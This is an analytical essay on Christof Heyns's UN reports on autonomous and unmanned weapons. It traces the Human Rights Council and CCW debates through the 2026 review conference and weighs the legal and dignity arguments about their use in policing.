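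WILPF reported that, at an event in Geneva that June, Heyns named three situations in which human rights law fills a gap. It protects the dignity of combatants in war, governs the police, including their use of tear gas and electric shocks, and covers operations below the threshold of armed conflict, such as much of counter-terrorism.

The second and third of these make a strong case. The CCW, as amended in 2001, excludes riots and isolated acts of violence because they are not armed conflicts. A protocol might still restrict the police indirectly, as the one on blinding lasers does by forbidding states to transfer those weapons to anybody. But weapons treaties do not always protect people outside war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets the police use it. The argument about combatants is a weaker reason to involve the Council, because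 a conference on the laws of war can also discuss their dignity, as the one in May did.

### The Council debate of 12 June 2014

When Heyns presented the April report to the Council, 32 states and groups spoke, and nine of them mentioned autonomous weapons. Brazil, Pakistan and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation agreed with him that the Council should stay involved. Cuba welcomed his attention to the subject. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to leave the issue to disarmament forums such as the CCW. China and Russia expressed interest but took no position on which forum should handle it.

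There are good arguments for the Australian, British and American view. Governments send weapons experts to the CCW, and the May meeting had heard from roboticists and military officers as well as lawyers. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any outcome must be accepted by the states most likely to build the weapons. The Council decides by majority, so it could pass a resolution over the objections of the main military powers, but they could then ignore it. Two bodies working on the same question might also produce different definitions, and a government could choose the one that suited it.

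Heyns had not asked the Council to negotiate a treaty or replace the CCW, however, and his recommendations would have done little to hinder the disarmament talks. Policing falls outside the CCW's scope, so Council work on it would not have duplicated the CCW's. The consensus rule ensures that states accept any result they reach, but they may not reach one. In June 2014 that concern was theoretical, because the CCW had just agreed on a mandate unusually quickly.

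The Council took no separate decision on autonomous weapons that month. It renewed the Special Rapporteur's mandate for three years, with a general instruction to keep examining situations where early action might stop them from getting worse. In October, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the 69th UN General Assembly First Committee* (2014) still urged states to widen the discussion to other forums, including the Council.

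### From informal talks to the 2026 review conference

The CCW's member states held further informal meetings in 2015 and 2016 and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the group's members agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. They could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 the member states told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to finish by the review conference of 2026.

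Frustrated states also went to the General Assembly, where no one has a veto. Resolution 78/241, adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It affirmed that human rights law, as well as humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons, as Heyns had argued, though the resolution's title kept the word "lethal". A second resolution in 2024 led to consultations in New York in May 2025, open to every UN member. The United States voted for both, then joined Russia in voting against a third in 2025. These resolutions are not binding, and none opened treaty negotiations.

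The Council returned to the subject in October 2022 with resolution 51/22, which asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study what new military technologies mean for human rights, with a report due in 2025. This was the sort of work Heyns had recommended eight years earlier, and the Council has left the drafting of rules to others.

In April 2014 Heyns wrote that nobody had yet deployed autonomous weapons. By November 2026 activists said that drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that humans still remotely controlled the semi-autonomous drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

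The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states at least begin negotiating one. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on the first day that the two countries looked set to oppose negotiations. Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

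Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how states cut back the text. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed enough to be useful. On Friday delegates were discussing a "framework protocol". In the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

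Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". Løvold called it non-committal. It goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because states are now supposed to write an instrument, not just list what might go into one. But the consensus rule still gives every member, including Russia and the United States, a veto over the result, and it has so far prevented a treaty. Australia, Britain and the United States could have cited the same rule in 2014 as the CCW's strength.

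Heyns's other worry has also proved reasonable. Løvold says Friday's draft was about specifying and codifying humanitarian law. Even a completely successful protocol on those lines could still not cover police weapons.

Campaigners now want to move the negotiations out of the CCW. The full title of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) includes the words "We must take the issue elsewhere." Groups of states dissatisfied with what the CCW could agree on have previously negotiated bans outside it, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could cover policing as well as war. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the earlier bans, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have to start without them too.

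## The August 2014 report to the General Assembly and unmanned weapons in policing

Heyns's second 2014 report (A/69/265, dated 6 August) covered four topics: regional human rights systems, less lethal and unmanned weapons in law enforcement, the resumption of executions in some countries, and statistical indicators. The weapons take up 25 paragraphs, only about half of which concern drones and robots.

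Heyns starts, in paragraph 67, from the principle that better technology brings heavier duties. If a device lets the police control and record their use of force more precisely, they bear more responsibility when they use too much. By the same principle, a police force could also have a duty to use a robot that hurts fewer people than its officers do.

### Less lethal weapons

The 1990 Basic Principles require police to use graduated force. Heyns concluded that officers who have tear gas or rubber bullets should, where appropriate, use them instead of firearms. But these weapons can also kill, and he cited human rights organizations' reports on rubber-coated metal bullets in the West Bank, tear gas in Bahrain and electric-shock weapons in the United States. In a confined space, tear gas can build up or cause a stampede.

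He also worried that officers might treat the label "less lethal" as permission to fire. The law requires them to use no more force than each case demands, whatever the weapon. Firing a rubber bullet at someone who would have left if asked is unlawful, even if it only bruises him.

Heyns wanted detailed standards for how accurate a projectile must be, how hard it may hit, and how much electricity or chemical irritant a weapon may deliver. Police should not fire electric-shock weapons at people standing on walls, for example. He suggested that each country set up an independent panel, free of commercial and police interests, to test the whole weapon in realistic conditions, such as in the dark or in riot gear. He also asked states to consider export controls beyond those in the Arms Trade Treaty.

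### Unmanned weapons on sale in 2014

Companies were already selling or developing unmanned weapons for the police and private security firms. Heyns listed several:

- The Skunk Riot Control Copter, from the South African company Desert Wolf, was a drone for controlling crowds, supposedly without endangering protesters or guards.
- Chaotic Moon Studios, in the United States, was developing a drone that fires an 80,000-volt dart at an intruder or a fleeing suspect.
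- The Shadowhawk, from the American company Vanguard Defense Industries, could carry grenade launchers, a shotgun or an electric-shock weapon with a range of 100 feet.

There were also ground robots that could fire tear gas or rubber bullets or mark people with paint. Heyns thought buyers might use such machines to guard prisons, borders and pipelines, or to hunt poachers and escaped prisoners.

His list shows there was a market, but not that police were using these weapons on anyone. Much of it comes from press reports and manufacturers, and his source for the Shadowhawk was Prison Planet, a website known for conspiracy theories. He said Brazil and the United Arab Emirates were using robots, but these only monitored crowds.

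Most of the weapons Heyns named had a human operator. The closest to an autonomous weapon was a German system that releases tear gas if an intruder ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. It is probably automatic rather than autonomous by the distinction Heyns drew in 2013. Still, no human decides whether to gas a particular intruder, who may be a burglar or a child who cannot read the warning.

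### A harder line for the police than for armies

Heyns did not consider remotely controlled armed drones inherently unlawful in war, but he was less sure about unmanned weapons in policing. In paragraph 86 he called for serious consideration of whether unmanned systems, especially autonomous ones, can be lawful police weapons at all, even when the force is less lethal, but he left the question open.

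Heyns reasoned that a state has a different relationship with the people it protects than with its enemies, so a police officer must consider each person's circumstances and intentions. An officer who sees a man running with a knife must work out whether he is chasing someone or fleeing an attacker. He added that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone, which removes an important alternative to force. He also doubted that autonomous weapons could determine how much force is permissible, because they have so little ability to interpret human intentions and behaviour.

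The first two points mainly rule out sending the machine alone. They do not count heavily against remote control as such, because a person flying a drone can judge intentions, though only through a camera, and officers can make the arrest if they are nearby. Heyns (2016) later took a narrower position in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*. He wrote that autonomy can even increase people's control if they keep meaningful control over the machine, and that only fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement.

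There is also a good argument that remote weapons could make the police less violent. Officers sometimes shoot because they fear for their lives, which the law allows if the threat is imminent. A drone operator is in no such danger and, under the "protect life" principle, may not kill someone to save a drone, so he can wait and look again. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, again accepted the military version of this argument, adding that more restrained use of force by robots might save many lives over many encounters.

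But a weapon that puts its user at no risk is easier to use. In *Out from the shadows*, Acheson (2016) reports that the scholar Pablo Kalmanovitz warned at that year's CCW meeting that lower risk to an attacking force could lead to more attacks during a war. The police might likewise break up a demonstration from the air when they would have left it alone if they had to enter the crowd. In his 2013 United Nations report, Heyns relayed psychologists' warning that overwhelming force against demonstrators can provoke more violence.

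A case from Dallas in July 2016 shows how both arguments can apply at once. A gunman had killed five police officers. After hours of negotiation, the police killed him with explosives carried by a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot. Using the robot spared officers a very dangerous assault, but they could also have kept waiting instead of killing him. Under Heyns's test, the danger of going in to get him would not justify the killing. The police would have to show that he was about to kill or seriously injure someone.

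### The striking mine workers

Heyns used the example of unmanned weapons deployed against striking mine workers to show how such weapons might offend human dignity. Even if the weapons were less lethal, he wrote, people could easily see this as "less than human treatment". He did not name a particular strike, but South African police had shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana in August 2012.

Suppose several thousand strikers, some carrying sticks, gather outside a mine and refuse to leave. The police must find out whether anyone is in danger, try to talk to the strikers, and direct any force at those who are violent. Officers on the ground can do this, though they may do it badly. The operator of a drone that fires pepper pellets would find it harder to negotiate, and the pepper may also reach peaceful strikers. An autonomous drone would have to determine, without human judgment, whether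 a striker raising a stick is making a threat or only gesturing.

Heyns would object even if the drone made no mistakes, because he thought the workers would feel that the police were adding insult to injury. He offered no evidence for this prediction. What the drone replaces also matters. The police at Marikana fired live ammunition. Pepper pellets would almost certainly have killed fewer people, and many strikers would prefer them to bullets even if they found the drone insulting.

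The example is more convincing as a warning about private security. A mining company with its own drones could break up a strike without calling the police, and its guards might have less training and supervision than police officers.

### Dropping "lethal", and the proposed expert group

In a footnote, Heyns dropped the word "lethal" so that the discussion would include police weapons. That May, Amnesty International (2014) had used "autonomous weapons systems" to cover both lethal and less lethal machines. It had also asked states to extend the moratorium to less lethal robots that could kill. Heyns took part in an Amnesty event on the subject in June, so the organization may have influenced him. In 2017 Heyns gave the more technical reason that an autonomous weapon is a platform, which can carry lethal or less lethal weapons.

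In 2015 the US state of North Dakota prohibited only lethal weapons on police drones, which left the police free to arm them with tear gas or electric-shock weapons.

In paragraph 88, Heyns asked the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene an expert group on less lethal weapons and unmanned systems in policing and private security. The group would examine which weapons are legal and how to restrict their use. The High Commissioner would then recommend to the Human Rights Council a process for filling any gaps in the rules.

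Heyns presented the report to the General Assembly's human rights committee on 22 October 2014. According to ICLA's *A drone is not a cop* (2014), he said that a remotely controlled drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people in need. According to the press release, human rights weigh against handing police work to machines "if this means the police no longer have meaningful control". UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* omitted this condition, which made Heyns sound opposed to any such use of machines.

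The 2014 report leaves "meaningful human control" undefined, despite Heyns's earlier hopes. In 2017 he suggested that people have enough control if someone can properly answer for what the weapon does, even if no one approves every shot. Programming the weapon and being able to override it might be enough, provided that events move slowly enough for a person to intervene. He thought a person might have sufficient control when sending a weapon into one building to attack one identified commander soon afterwards.

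This account is somewhat circular. Heyns wanted human control so that someone could be held responsible, but he judged whether humans had control by asking whether anyone could be held responsible. This test helps with the commander in the building, but it is less useful for a weapon that patrols a city for a month, because people disagree about whether its programmer deserves the blame.

### The argument from dignity

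In the 2013 United Nations report, Heyns asked whether it would be wrong to let robots decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. If it is, he wrote, nothing else can justify using them. He believed a human must make the decision and bear the moral cost of each death, which machines cannot do because they "lack morality and mortality". He cited a description of robots exterminating people like "vermin". He also pointed out that soldiers sometimes show mercy the law does not require, while a robot built only to meet the legal minimum would not.

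Heyns developed the argument in 2017. He wrote that an autonomous weapon reduces people to the zeros and ones of computer code and leaves them with no one to appeal to for mercy. He added that it also affects the dignity of those on whose behalf it kills, because it takes a moral choice away from them. Heyns drew on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which expressly protects dignity, and on the African Commission's view that the right to life is a right to a "dignified life".

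Heyns acknowledged the objection that it makes no difference to a dead man whether a person or a machine chose him as a target. Artillery crews often cannot see the people they kill either. He admitted that many targets in modern war have no real chance to appeal to anyone, but replied that autonomous weapons would remove even the hope of doing so. That loss seems small compared with people's lives. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, and she advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

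Heyns's position is hardest to defend if autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He acknowledged that a ban could then lead to more deaths, but replied that human rights law already accepts such losses, since it forbids torture even when torture might reveal where a bomb is. The comparison is imperfect because torture inflicts something on the victim that lawful questioning does not, whereas Heyns conceded in a footnote that a rocket kills in the same way whether a person or a machine decides to launch it. A ban would also put civilians at greater risk for the sake of a principle they may not share.

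Heyns's comparison of autonomous weapons with the mandatory death penalty is better. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it requires judges to sentence to death everyone convicted of a certain crime, because a judge must be able to consider the individual case. Someone who programs an autonomous weapon also decides in advance, without knowing the person it will kill.

Heyns also cited a 2006 German ruling against a law that let the government shoot down hijacked airliners. The court was protecting the innocent people on board. It did not think that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would violate the attackers' dignity, so the ruling gives little support to a dignity claim on behalf of enemy fighters.

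The dignity argument is stronger in policing than in war, because the police have to consider each person as an individual. If a machine cannot do that, its use of force is unlawful on ordinary legal grounds, and dignity helps explain why the law has this rule. If a machine can do it, Heyns needs the more disputed claim that only a human may decide to use force.

### Can a machine judge a crowd?

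Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) repeats Heyns's doubts about machine judgement and adds practical concerns. Protesters may carry mock weapons or wear gas masks to make a point. Software said to detect weapons on video may miss a tone of voice or a facial expression. People may also react to an armed robot with fear, which the robot could mistake for a threat.

Other parts of Human Rights Watch's case have dated quickly. It saw little prospect of a weapon that could talk to people and defuse a standoff. By 2026, general-purpose AI models could hold a fluent conversation and describe what people in a video were doing, which machines could not do well in 2014. Human Rights Watch also cites results published in 2018, in which two facial-analysis programs got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong more than 34 percent of the time. Those results are weak evidence of how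 a current model would judge a crowd.

A system that describes a scene fluently can still make unreliable decisions about force. Suppose five people in a demonstration of 10,000 are violent, and a system detects all five but wrongly flags one in every thousand peaceful people. It would flag about 15 people, about ten of them peaceful. Human officers also make mistakes, and Heyns accepted that machines should be compared with people rather than with perfection, though he wanted closer scrutiny of machines. Because technology has improved since 2014, the claim that machines will never be able to make such judgments is now a weaker basis for a permanent ban.

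### Later rules and police practice

Heyns led the drafting of a general comment on the right to life, which the African Commission adopted in 2015. It said that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control. In February 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, published a joint report on the policing of demonstrations. They called for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no such control. Acheson quotes them as saying that officers using advanced technology must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". An officer could apparently satisfy this rule by personally pressing the button from a distance, so it restricts armed police drones but does not prohibit them.

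The Human Rights Committee went further in General Comment 37 of July 2020, on peaceful assembly, which Heyns also led the drafting of. Human Rights Watch quotes its rule that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". But the rule describes these weapons as systems that can use *lethal* force on participants without meaningful human intervention, so read literally, it does not cover a robot that fires only tear gas, the kind of weapon Heyns had wanted to bring into the discussion in 2014.

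Heyns's proposal for an expert group led to UN guidance on less lethal weapons. According to Casey-Maslen's *Police use of force*, Heyns led a year of meetings with the High Commissioner's office, attended by police officers, diplomats, weapons experts and lawyers. The office published the final guidance in 2020. Under the guidance, states should review the legality of a weapon before buying it and have it tested independently of the manufacturer, much as Heyns had suggested. The guidance also rules out some weapons for police use, including spiked batons and lasers designed to blind people permanently.

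The guidance examines eight kinds of weapon in detail, from batons and pepper spray to water cannon and acoustic weapons. None is a drone or a robot, though a drone could carry several of them. ICLA's *less lethal weapons* notes the guidance's use in a South African High Court judgment about security forces who killed a civilian. In July 2021 the Human Rights Council recommended that states bring their laws on police use of force into line with international standards, including the guidance.

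In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let the police kill with remotely controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed itself a week later after protests. In February 2024 the police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi, and some farmers flew kites to try to bring them down. The 2016 rule on personal control would not have prevented this use of tear gas if officers released it themselves. The farmers would have a stronger complaint under the older rule that police may use only the minimum force necessary, because gas dropped from above also reaches people who have done nothing violent.
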